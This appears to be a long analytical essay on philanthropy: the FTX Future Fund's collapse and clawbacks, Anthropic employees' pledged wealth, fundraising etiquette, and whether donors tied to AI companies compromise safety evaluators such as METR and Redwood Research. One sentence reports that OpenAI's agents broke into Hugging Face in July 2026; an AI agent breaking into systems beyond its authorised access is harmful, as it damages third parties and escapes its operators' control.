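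That clears the charities' staff of complicity, the most serious suspicion, but does not settle whether MacAskill and Beckstead should have done more with the warnings they received. Effective Ventures has kept the details of the Mintz investigation private to protect witnesses' confidences and its own legal position. Zach Robinson, who took over the American charity in January 2023, explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* why he does not plan another inquiry. Mintz's investigation and related work had cost over $750,000 in legal fees, and he thinks people would share what they know only in confidence, so a new investigator could not publish enough to persuade sceptics.

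### Resignations, unpaid grants and clawbacks

The fund's staff resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022. Fortune (2022) quotes them as "devastated" that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

People had already made plans around money the fund had promised them. Of its first 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, many of them to students or people changing careers, who rarely have savings to cover a missing payment. Larger organisations had been careless. In what Robinson calls a clear mistake, some Effective Ventures projects in 2022 spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were drawing on the charities' general funds.

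Grantees who had already been paid faced a possible clawback. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people winding it up try to recover money for its creditors. They can often reclaim gifts from the previous two years if the company was already insolvent when it made them, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. State laws may let them go back further. A charity usually can't defend itself as a supplier could, by showing that it gave something of commercial value in return.

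Suppose the fund promised a charity $1 million, half in spring and half in December, and by November the charity has spent the first $500,000 on salaries. It will never get the second half, and FTX's creditors may demand the first half back. The charity now has to raise up to $1 million, and few donors would be happy to see half of that go to the creditors instead of the charity's work.

Effective Ventures reported in *EV updates* (2023) that it had settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate by paying $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, according to a passage from the regulator's report reprinted in *habryka's quick takes*. The money came either from the original FTX gifts or from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement. There was also a moral reason to repay, because prosecutors alleged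 that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits for charitable gifts, among other things.

The collapse also ended Effective Ventures as an umbrella for the movement. A claim over one project's grant threatened the other projects, because they all shared the same legal entities. By the time Robinson wrote, every member of both boards had left and the charities were turning their projects into independent organisations.

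For months, lawyers' advice also kept people from talking about what had happened. In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures' staff needed approval for any public statement about FTX. MacAskill had a post ready in March 2023, but he says that Mintz suggested it might resign from the investigation if he published it. Members of the movement therefore argued about TIME's allegations for a year without hearing from MacAskill, whom the allegations most concerned.

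### Did dependence make leaders slow to doubt?

Critics think Bankman-Fried's money protected him. Someone who had worked with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance "if [he] wasn't super wealthy". An early Alameda employee said that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement, helped by his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people who wanted jobs there from speaking out. One commenter on MacAskill's reflections gave no weight to earlier critics' later work with the fund, because that work brought them closer to its money.

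The movement did not yet depend on Bankman-Fried's fortune in 2018. Alameda was losing money, and MacAskill says he believed those who thought it would fail. People did hope that Alameda would produce large donations, but friendship and uncertainty about a quarrel between founders explain the early response better than dependence does. By late 2021 Bankman-Fried had billions, and Beckstead and MacAskill had to decide whether to work with his foundation. Dependence is much more likely to have influenced that decision and others' willingness to question it.

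The movement's leaders could have missed the fraud even if the donor's money had not distorted their judgment. Professional investors with their own money at stake missed it too, and Robinson doubts that even the stricter donor checks his charities later adopted would have caught it. But without detecting the fraud, the leaders could still have kept FTX's name off the fund, stopped vouching for FTX's owner and told grantees not to spend money before it arrived. The warnings of 2018 justified all of these precautions, which would have risked little except perhaps the donor's goodwill.

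Defenders of the fund point to its regrantors, more than 100 people who could direct its money. The staff thought that most of the projects the regrantors found would otherwise have escaped notice. One regrant funded $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism, which a donor trying to buy agreement would be unlikely to support. But the fund kept the regrantors' names secret, so applicants could not easily tell whom to approach. The staff estimated that about 80 per cent of the money regrantors gave went to projects the staff would probably have been happy to fund on their own judgement. Regranting seems to have widened the search for projects more than it changed which kinds of project could get money.

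The regranting program also gave less protection than MacAskill hoped when he described it as a way to diversify funding. An applicant turned down by one regrantor could try another with different views, which was an improvement on having a single funder. But every regrantor's budget came from the same fortune, so they all ran out of money in the same week.

### Harms that honest money would also have done

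Even if FTX had been honest and had prospered, money would have drawn newcomers, salaries would have caused resentment, and the fund's leaders would have overlapped with its grantees. All of this was under way before anybody knew of the fraud. Habryka would still have found himself looking for plans big enough for the budget. Some of these problems would probably have got worse, since the fund intended to keep growing. These problems are the ones most likely to return with the wealth of Anthropic's staff in 2026, which comes from a real business.

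Grantees would also have lost their expected payments if FTX had been honest but ruined by a fall in cryptocurrency prices. They might have faced clawbacks too, because an insolvent donor's gifts can be recoverable even if the donor deceived nobody.

The fraud involved stealing from customers, led to a criminal case and damaged the reputation of everyone who had praised Bankman-Fried. It also changes how to judge the grants that did some good, since they may have been funded with money that customers never agreed to give.

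Grantees can guard against an ordinary crash by spending only money they have already received. To guard against a clawback, they would also need enough reserves to repay what they had spent. Few young organisations have such reserves, and a fund that approved grants in 72 hours so that people could start work at once was unlikely to ask them to build them first.

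## Anthropic's staff and the approach to new donors

The Future Fund had an application form and paid people to read the applications. Most of the people who became rich when Anthropic went public in November 2026 have no such staff. They are engineers and researchers with demanding jobs, and charities had already been writing to them for months. About half of Anthropic's employees had promised shares to charity before the listing.

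The wealth of Anthropic's staff is safer than Bankman-Fried's in one respect, because it comes from a business with real customers. If the share price collapses, future gifts will shrink, but creditors will have no claim on past ones unless the donor goes bankrupt. Jeff Kaufman of the biosecurity group SecureBio made a similar point in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026).

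### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Transformer put the pledge's value at $37.8 billion in March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that this figure had doubled by October. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts it at $112 billion, based on the $83 a share that the first public buyers paid. The increase came entirely from the rise in the company's price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that Anthropic, in its filing for the listing, calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

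The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a company that Anthropic owns outright, which lets it choose between large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's board may add up to 2 per cent more each time the share price rises by half, with the first step at $124.50. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes the filing, adds that the price must close above the step on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. The board decides what the fund pays out until it agrees on a way of governing the fund. Anthropic has given no timetable for distributing the shares.

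Staff can pledge shares too, and about half of them do. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, staff had pledged about $23 billion and the company would add about $53 billion. That averages $2.30 for each dollar pledged, which implies that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to employees on the three-to-one terms.

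The table below recalculates the fund and both staff figures at $83 a share, to match the founders' pledge.

| Money | Value | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Pledged and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | In a subsidiary, with no payout date |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Pledged, but most staff must wait to give the bulk of their shares |
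| Company match on staff pledges | $46 billion | Promised, and dependent on the staff's gifts |
| Research on AI and jobs, fellowships at nonprofits, Bay Area charities | $400 million | Committed by the company |
| First gifts to Bay Area charities | $500,000 | Paid |

The $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, another San Francisco charity. Charities have received more than this so far, because staff also give privately, but nobody publishes a total. Anthropic recorded $541 million in expenses for the staff match in 2025, so the match was already large before the listing.

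Everything else about the windfall is a projection. Pollard cites a May calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. That would raise American charitable giving by about 6 per cent from its 2025 total of $617 billion. The Anthropic promises in the table total $248 billion, enough to supply $37 billion a year for almost seven years if the share price holds and everyone gives what they promised.

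Fundraisers care about individual employees because one engineer could give enough to fund a small charity for ten years. Anthropic has 5,300 staff. If half of them take part and hold all the pledged stock, the average participant has pledged about $7.5 million, and the match raises that to $25 million. Early employees will have far more than recent ones.

### The wait before staff can sell

The wait before staff can sell their shares is usually summarised as 180 days after the listing, which would be until 17 May 2027. For some staff it could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results, while the co-founders may have to wait a full year to sell some of their shares.

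MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that directors, officers, and current and former employees and consultants, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. At $83 a share, these were worth about $26 billion. More shares become available for sale on 15 December and on three dates in January and February, though these include other investors' shares. Anthropic had also let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of stock privately in February 2026. So a minority of donors already have cash, though Pollard is right that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

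A gift may take much longer to reach a charity. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, since Anthropic has arrangements with firms that run them. If an early employee gives $1 million of stock and the company adds its $3 million match, $4 million is set aside for charity, but no law requires the fund to pay out any of it in a given year.

Experts disagree about how quickly the donors will act. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, one of those firms, told Pollard that people in AI "are giving now". David Callahan of Inside Philanthropy told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's staff to follow through eventually. Nash sees only people who have opened an account, so Callahan's view is probably the better guide to those who haven't.

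Charities are already making plans. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment to supply many more phones to people who lack one. In December 2025, Kaufman argued that small donors should give now, because if large sums will reach his favourite charities next year, a dollar is worth more to them this year. On this reasoning, the prospect of large donations encourages small ones instead of crowding them out, at least until the large sums arrive.

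### The approach as donors meet it

Jack Lewars advises donors at his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a fund for global health charities. Employees of leading AI companies told him they were each getting up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. They suspected that the senders had harvested their addresses from websites or guessed them from the pattern of known ones. In *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, Lewars (2026) also recounts that someone in a WhatsApp group asked for donation ideas to pass on to Anthropic employees. Everyone in the group, including Lewars, proposed their own charity, fund or pet project, and many of the proposals plainly did not fit the request.

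*Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, a forum post by an employee of Senterra Funders who writes as ElliotTep, lists ways of approaching donors that, unlike an email asking for money, hide their purpose. Senterra advises donors on animal charities. ElliotTep says it is fairly common for someone to ask a donor for advice on a project and then turn the meeting into a request for funding. Fundraisers also pitch a grant in terms of the donor's values instead of their own aims. For example, a charity whose real aim is to reduce the suffering of chickens might tell a donor who cares about the climate that its work cuts emissions.

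That pitch is dishonest, and it can lead to distortion later. A climate donor will want to know how much the charity has reduced emissions. Beef causes far more emissions than chicken, so the quickest way to improve the figure is to persuade people to eat less beef. But many will eat more chicken instead, and because it takes many chickens to produce as much meat as one cow, more animals will suffer. The charity must then admit that it misled the donor, lose the grant, or do work that defeats its purpose.

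James Özden ran nonprofits before he joined a foundation, and within about a month he noticed that people treated him differently. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, he recalls that people he barely knew suddenly wanted to "catch up" or get his feedback on subjects in which he had no expertise. He had done the same to funders in his previous jobs. When old acquaintances suggested meeting, he wondered about their motives, even where he had no reason to. People also laughed at his jokes, which he says are not good, listened to him more closely and agreed with him more often.

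The agreement matters more than the laughter. Funders who hear little dissent will overrate their own ideas, and Özden admits that the attention inflated his ego. He thinks much of the agreement is unconscious, so the people who agree may not be lying, but it is still a mild form of self-censorship. It is hard to detect because a donor can't tell who would have argued with somebody poorer. One reader replied to Özden that colleagues had recommended studying digital flashcards of important funders' faces before a big charity conference, to spot them quickly across a room.

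Özden gives away his employer's money professionally, so he can blame a refusal on his foundation's strategy, although he still finds it hard to say no to friends. An Anthropic employee in San Francisco is giving away personal wealth and may share a house or friends with people who work at charities. ElliotTep imagines such a donor enjoying a conversation at a party while wondering whether it will lead to a pitch the next week.

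Publicity gives them another reason to be careful. In a 2010 guest post for GiveWell about choosing a charity, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that an adult's death is "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that a former White House official cited the line in October 2026 as one of the "insane beliefs" of people at Anthropic. Anybody who compares ways of saving lives has to make judgements like this one. Donors who see such a reaction may keep their reasoning private, which would make it harder for charities and critics to learn why one project got money and another did not.

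### Two hundred charities and one inbox

Charities can create this pressure even if none of them behaves badly. If 200 charities each write to the same engineer once a quarter, the engineer receives 800 messages a year, or about 15 a week, though no sender would consider four polite messages a year pestering. At ten minutes each, reading and answering them takes two and a half hours a week, on top of a job that may already take 60 to 80 hours.

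If one charity stops, the total falls from 800 to 796. The engineer will not notice the difference, but the charity gives up its chance of a gift. Each charity therefore has a reason to continue, even if all 200 would prefer that everyone stopped. This is a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each member of a group leave the whole group worse off.

The waste may be large. If the engineer gives away the same amount regardless, the 800 messages can only change who receives it, and the charities have paid fundraisers to compete against each other. If all 200 charities wrote quarterly to the roughly 2,650 employees who take part in Anthropic's match, they would send more than two million messages a year. The messages could even reduce what charities receive, if the engineer finds them so unpleasant that the money stays in a donor-advised fund.

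A commenter on ElliotTep's post who works in global health said that fundraisers in that field accept the problem as normal, and that the arrangement works better than one might expect. But most global health money comes from governments and large foundations, which employ people to deal with requests. Rich individuals in that field also tend to be older and harder to meet socially. Effective altruism has many donors in their twenties and thirties who go to the same conferences and parties as the people seeking their money.

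### How guarded donors choose

A donor who gets 15 requests a week cannot investigate them all, and the simplest defence is to ignore anyone unfamiliar. Lewars therefore thinks unsolicited pitches have almost no chance of success, and that they make the donor warier of the next person, who may have something better to offer. Even though he reads pitches for a living, the most common unread message in his own inbox is about a project he hasn't got round to.

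The next defence is to rely on an adviser or a fund. ElliotTep reports that most Anthropic employees he has talked to would rather find a fund manager they trust than compare individual charities, which some of them have found stressful. They already have to choose between causes such as AI safety, global health and animals, and then between the funds within each. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a centre for philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked very hard in one area of technology usually know little about the problems they hope to solve. An adviser who knows more about those problems can help.

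Donors and advisers who are short of time also favour work that is easy to assess. Lewars tells charities to become "legibly excellent". He takes the idea of legibility from another forum writer, Justin Steele, who defines it as how easily funders can judge someone with tools they already trust. Those tools include a measured track record, a clear account of how the work leads to results, a familiar credential and an introduction from a friend. Lewars also wants charities to have costed plans for growth, with proper managers, finance staff and systems for monitoring front-line work, because many donors want groups that could use two or three times as much money next year.

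When a charity sends Özden its goals, he almost always cuts them by at least half before asking how valuable they are. He is sceptical of anyone who claims that important work can't be measured. He is also wary of plans that promise an enormous benefit with a 1 per cent chance of success, since the true chance of something like changing a national law may be 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. These precautions are sensible for someone whom applicants regularly mislead. But the same discount applies to an honest charity that states a realistic goal, and the charity may learn to double its goals in response.

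Together, these factors favor work that is easy to measure and people with connections. A charity that hands out mosquito nets can count nets and deaths, but a researcher with a new argument about how advanced AI might fail has no comparable figures. A young researcher in a country with few effective altruists may also lack the introduction. Lewars accepts that good work can lose out because outsiders find it hard to assess. The preference for groups that can triple their budgets adds to this effect, and Habryka had noticed a similar bias in his own thinking during the FTX boom.

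### The argument over gatekeepers

Siobhan Ball replied to Lewars that his advice amounted to telling outsiders to prove themselves to the existing gatekeepers "and hope we choose to let you through". Lewars had mentioned his closeness to the donors several times, promoted his own fund and ended by recommending his own firm. Ball wondered whether he disliked direct approaches partly because the successful ones bypass people like him. A commenter raised the same suspicion about ElliotTep, describing him as a high-level lobbyist asking lower-level people not to lobby. ElliotTep's employer mainly asks Anthropic donors to give through the funds it recommends, and in his post he asks charities to apply to such funds instead of writing to the donors.

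Both men had disclosed these interests, and both defended their advice. Lewars granted that it was "at best convenient" for an intermediary to recommend intermediaries, but said anyone who regularly dealt with the donors would hear the same complaints. ElliotTep answered that the preference for funds had come from Anthropic's staff, and that he was happy to make introductions for those who wanted to support particular charities. Other commenters thought speculating about motives was itself harmful. One said it makes people reluctant to do anything that could look self-serving, including much useful work.

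Self-interested advice can still be correct, so it helps to look for places where it goes against the adviser's interest. Lewars names seven rival organisations before his own and argues that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as large. That counts in his favour, although a small adviser also gains if donors come to distrust big ones.

Neither side has offered more than anecdotes about whether direct approaches work. Ball reports success in writing to donors without an introduction, and another commenter would bet that charities that do so raise more. Lewars offers no count of pitches and gifts to support his claim that such approaches almost never succeed. Both sides could easily be right. If a charity writes to 300 employees and one of them gives $100,000, its director will reasonably call the effort a success, while the other 299 remember an unwanted email. A particular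 charity may therefore be right to write even if most recipients are irritated, but its success is weak evidence of what would happen if every charity did the same.

Abraham Rowe raised a larger worry under ElliotTep's post, that sending most gifts through the existing funds would concentrate control "in the hands of a few dozen people" who tend to agree with each other. His example was his own view that most of the good done for farmed animals comes from the first $20 million to $40 million a year, and that money beyond that is hard to spend well. Another commenter, a grantmaker in the field, strongly disagreed, arguing that fewer than 3,000 people in the world work on the problem full-time and that many important countries have hardly any campaigners. Rowe conceded that few people share his view. But according to him, no animal welfare fund holds it, so a donor who consulted only the funds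 would never learn of the dispute.

Advisers can have more influence than they intend. Some Anthropic employees told ElliotTep that they lacked guidance on how to divide their giving between causes, and he has been urging organisations to publish recommended default splits. In the table above, staff pledges and the match total about $66 billion. If the donors of half that money followed a default split, moving ten percentage points from one cause to another would redirect $3.3 billion. The commenter who disagreed with Rowe put all current spending on farmed animals at about $250 million a year. A few people writing a default to save donors time could therefore decide whether farmed animal work receives 13 years' worth of its current funding.

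Giving charities direct access would not spread this power evenly either. The groups best placed to befriend Anthropic's engineers are those with San Francisco offices, good speakers and money for fundraisers. A small laboratory in Nairobi might do better applying to a fund with an open application form than competing for invitations to dinner with donors. ElliotTep also worries about cost, because each organisation will need several fundraisers if it has to court dozens of donors one by one.

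The critics do not all want unrestricted access to these donors either. Lewars observed that most readers of the forum would not like conventional philanthropic advisers such as Bridgespan to have free access, because they think such firms pay too little attention to cost-effectiveness. He joked that each party wants the line drawn just far enough out to include itself, a description that also fits his own position.

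Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, the adviser with the most to gain, said in July that the organisation might grow a lot but that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". Whether he is right depends mainly on the donors, and tired engineers will usually choose the best-known adviser.

### Norms for asking

The posts and their replies contain the start of a code of conduct for fundraisers. The simplest rule is to state the request first and make it easy to refuse. A charity that wants $80,000 to employ a researcher for a year can say so in the first line of a message, add that no reply is necessary, and not write again if it gets none. The donor can then decide in a minute, without first meeting for coffee to discuss something else. If the 200 charities in the example each wrote once and took silence as a refusal, the engineer would get about four messages a week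 in the first year and hardly any after that.

ElliotTep wants fundraisers to be direct about their requests and also to let relationships with donors be real. A commenter found this advice hard to combine, because an early request can spoil a friendship that is developing well. He sometimes could not tell whether he was just enjoying a donor's company or had an agenda. Fundraisers can partly address this by telling the donor that tonight is not about money and that any request will come later, in writing.

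**Charities should also tell funders about their failures without being asked.** Özden usually learns of a grantee's troubles from other funders or friends. When an organisation tells him itself, he trusts its good news much more afterwards. He says that leaders who close an ineffective project almost always gain standing with funders, and he gives the example of the Maternal Health Initiative, whose founders shut it down after concluding that their programme brought little benefit. But charities have reason to be nervous about this advice. Such closures are very rare, so the ones funders praise may be unusually admirable, and a charity that admits to a mediocre year might lose its grant. Donors can make candour safer by telling grantees in advance which kinds of bad news will not affect a renewal.

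Özden has heard charities say they would lay off staff or collapse without his money. He did not change his funding, and neither happened. This false urgency will make it harder for a charity in real danger to convince him.

Advisers need to disclose their interests in enough detail to be useful to donors. ElliotTep's footnote names his employer and what it recommends, which is a good start. A donor should also learn who pays the adviser, whether the fee rises with the amount given, which funds the adviser runs or helps oversee, and which plausible alternatives the adviser left out. The last of these is the most revealing, because an adviser can describe every recommended option honestly and still omit all the competitors. Donors should ask for all this before discussing any particular charity, since it is awkward to question an adviser's motives after months of friendly help.

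Supporting many advisers would do more to reduce the concentration of power than the other proposals. Commenters suggested new funds, lists of independent advisers, conversations with experienced donors outside effective altruism, and funding circles, in which donors share research but control their own gifts. All of these have drawbacks. Advisers from outside the movement would give more weight to an organisation's track record and local roots and less to estimates of cost-effectiveness, which some donors would consider a mistake. New funds often have inexperienced managers, and one commenter worried about people with short records giving away tens of millions of dollars with little accountability.

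More advisers will also make little difference if they all trained at the same few organisations and recommend the same charities. A donor can easily check for this by asking each fund who thinks its next $10 million would be badly spent, and talking to that person. On farmed animals, that person might well be Rowe, and a donor could hear his case and the reply to it in an afternoon.

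## Evaluators and critics funded by AI wealth

Many of the charities hoping for gifts from Anthropic's staff work on subjects like malaria, where nothing they find could hurt Anthropic. Others test its models, investigate accidents at AI companies or argue for laws that would slow those companies down. If their donors hold AI shares, these groups may have to publish facts that make the donors poorer.

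### The money behind METR and Redwood Research

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies. The Audacious Project provided its first large institutional gift. Other supporters it names include the Pew and Packard charities, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and people at the trading firm Jane Street. A contract to advise the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income.

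METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters, but it says it has "many others," and money from either could reach it through pooled funds such as Longview's. Some of the donors it does name have ties to AI. Schmidt Sciences is funded by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, gave METR $548,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki entry *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*. METR lists its supporters without amounts, so outsiders can't tell what share of its budget donors like these cover.

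AI companies also give METR free use of their models, which METR calls significant. This saves METR money, and it could not test unreleased models without the companies' permission.

Redwood Research, which works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, depends much more on one funder. Open Philanthropy's grant pages show four grants in 2021 and another in 2022. Longterm Wiki's *Redwood Research — General Support (2023)* (2026) copies the record of a third round, and Good Ventures lists a smaller grant from 2025. The last row is Coefficient Giving's August 2026 commitment.

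| Year | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9.42 million | General support |
| 2022 | $10.7 million | General support for 18 months |
| 2023 | $5.3 million | General support |
| 2025 | $1.1 million | Work with outside researchers |
| 2026 | More than $70 million | Two years' funding |

The first four rows add up to $26.5 million, or about $5.3 million a year. The new commitment is worth at least $35 million a year, between six and seven times as much. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which would be consistent with one year of this commitment. Redwood's other donors have given far less. According to the EA Forum, it had received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $1.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by mid-2022.

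OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood. Redwood gets most of its known funding from people who have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, so a harsh report on OpenAI would, if anything, help their investment. Nothing suggests that this influenced Redwood. But evaluators with such funding could go easy on one company and be hard on its competitors, whereas the usual worry is that they will go easy on AI companies in general.

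### How much of Anthropic does Good Ventures own?

Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into "a nonprofit vehicle" in 2025. The tax filings do not show how much of the stake Good Ventures Foundation now holds. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the reported transfer. The balance sheet in the foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the previous year lists $2.41 billion in company shares and $2.34 billion in "other" investments, without naming any company.

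In September 2026, Bass (2026) gave a much larger figure on X, writing that the stake had grown to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Growth on that scale is possible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and if a $500 million stake had since grown to $7.7 billion, the company would be worth about $950 billion, ignoring shares issued since. That falls between its $380 billion valuation in March 2026 and its value of about $1.4 trillion at its listing price in November. But this doesn't show that Good Ventures received the whole stake or still has it.

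The claim that the shares are most of the portfolio is doubtful even using Bass's figure. The foundation had net assets of $7.76 billion in June 2024. If it kept those assets and added $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares, the shares would be just under half of the total. Good Ventures could settle this by publishing the number of Anthropic shares it holds.

The foundation may have a second tie to Anthropic. Divesh Makan is a partner at ICONIQ, the investment firm that led Anthropic's Series F funding round, according to a press release carried by Goldman Sachs. Good Ventures' tax return lists three directors, including a Divesh Makan who is probably the same person. If so, he would have a conflict of interest whenever the foundation decided whether to sell its Anthropic shares.

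Bass then argues that METR is effectively on Anthropic's payroll. This does not follow even if the $7.7 billion figure is right, because METR refuses Anthropic's money and does not list Good Ventures among its donors. The charge would be more plausible against Redwood, but a large stake proves only that a funder has a motive to exert influence, not that it has done so.

### How groups could drift without orders

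In the spring of 2026, some people in effective altruism began to discuss a subtler danger, which could arise without anyone at Anthropic or Good Ventures trying to influence others. Many effective altruists had gone to work at AI companies because they considered AI safety one of the most important problems. Some became rich there and gave money to AI safety, including to groups that evaluate the donors' own employers.

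A donor who works at Anthropic will probably like tests that fit into its safety policy and research that makes its models more reliable. The donor is less likely to support a group that wants Anthropic to stop. Holman and Bruner modelled this selection effect, which at first changes nobody's views. But directors notice which proposals succeed. They write more of those, hire people to carry them out, and stop proposing work that never gets funded. The research is then distorted, because what directors expect donors to want is changing what their groups study.

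Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented, so funders rely on experts to judge which work is valuable. Many of those experts work at AI companies or at groups funded by AI wealth. A whole field could move in the direction its donors prefer while everyone in it believed the change came from learning more.

The argument is weakest where it infers capture from shared preferences. Every movement funds work it believes in, and a group may agree with its donors because they are both right. Proponents reply that a group is captured once it can no longer publish findings that would threaten its donors, even if it has no such findings. By this definition, an institute that tests a drug with the maker's money is captured if it could not report that the drug failed, even if the drug works. But outsiders cannot tell whether a group could publish such findings when it has none.

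The argument does make predictions about the five years to 2031:

- Money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that have called for binding limits on advanced AI will see their funding grow more slowly than the field's average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or other donors outside the industry.

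It would be wrong by its own criteria if more than half the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

The first prediction depends on whether Good Ventures' money counts. If Coefficient Giving supplied 71 per cent of the field's funding, as Weiss-Blatt estimates, and half of that came from Anthropic shares, those shares would account for about 36 per cent of the field's funding before any employee donations. The prediction might therefore come true mainly because the share price rose. Both inputs are uncertain, though, and the couple's Facebook money is hard to separate from their Anthropic gains once both are in the same foundation.

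The second would not distinguish capture from honest disagreement, since donors may think that campaigns for a halt are unlikely to work or that a small campaign group cannot spend $30 million well. A fair comparison would need groups of similar quality and size, and would have to exclude the Future of Life Institute, because Buterin's gift lets it campaign without donations from Anthropic's staff.

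METR's own funding policy may make the third prediction come true, because METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. If its competitors accept such gifts and grow faster, nobody will have punished METR for an unwelcome finding. The result would still be worrying, since the evaluator with the strictest rule would have the smallest share of the work.

### Bak-Coleman on the AI Evaluator Forum

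The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter in November 2026 about "embedded evaluators", who would work inside AI companies much as government inspectors work inside nuclear power stations. In the letter, the forum asks companies to use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's members would not qualify.

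Bak-Coleman begins with the evaluators' staff. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown research centre supported by effective altruist donors and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman mapped such moves alongside the funding and found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He makes a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

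Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy and former OpenAI board member who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes how Carlsmith spent almost seven years doing research at the funder, then moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its models. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote one of Open Philanthropy's best-known reports on when powerful AI would arrive, now works at METR.

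An innocent explanation for these careers is that few people know how to test the most advanced models, and most of them learnt at AI companies or at groups funded by the same donors. A forum that excluded all of them would be more independent but much less competent. Former employees may also be harsher on a company than outsiders, because they know where to look for problems. But an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to be polite to it now, and rules about donations don't remove that reason.

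Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures". Few people would trust Cleaner Futures to inspect a refinery, even if the oil money reached it through a charity. He makes the same comparison with tobacco, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

The comparison with tobacco companies works well for public trust but less well for motive. A tobacco company that paid for research wanted people to keep smoking. Moskovitz and Tuna have paid for years of warnings about AI, including support for rules that could reduce the value of their own shares. They look more like an owner of oil shares who funds a campaign for a carbon tax. Bass thinks the warnings help Anthropic by making its products sound powerful and by encouraging regulation that favours it. If so, funding critics serves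 Anthropic, but not funding them would presumably have served it too. If both choices are treated as evidence of capture, we can't test the theory by looking at whom the donors fund.

Bak-Coleman's point holds despite this objection because it concerns what outsiders can reasonably believe. A citizen reading a METR report can see METR's funders and its staff's careers, but not anyone's motives.

### Replies to the critics

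Defenders say donors cannot take back what they have already given. If Moskovitz and Tuna put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, a rise in the share price no longer makes them richer. Bak-Coleman expects this reply and thinks it overlooks how the incentives are structured. Giving the shares away does remove the crudest motive, personal greed. But the nonprofit can spend more when the price rises, so anyone who believes in its work still has a reason to want Anthropic to do well. The reply also doesn't apply to money that has yet to arrive. Redwood's new funding lasts two years, after which it will need to ask again, and the Anthropic founders' large pledges are revocable.

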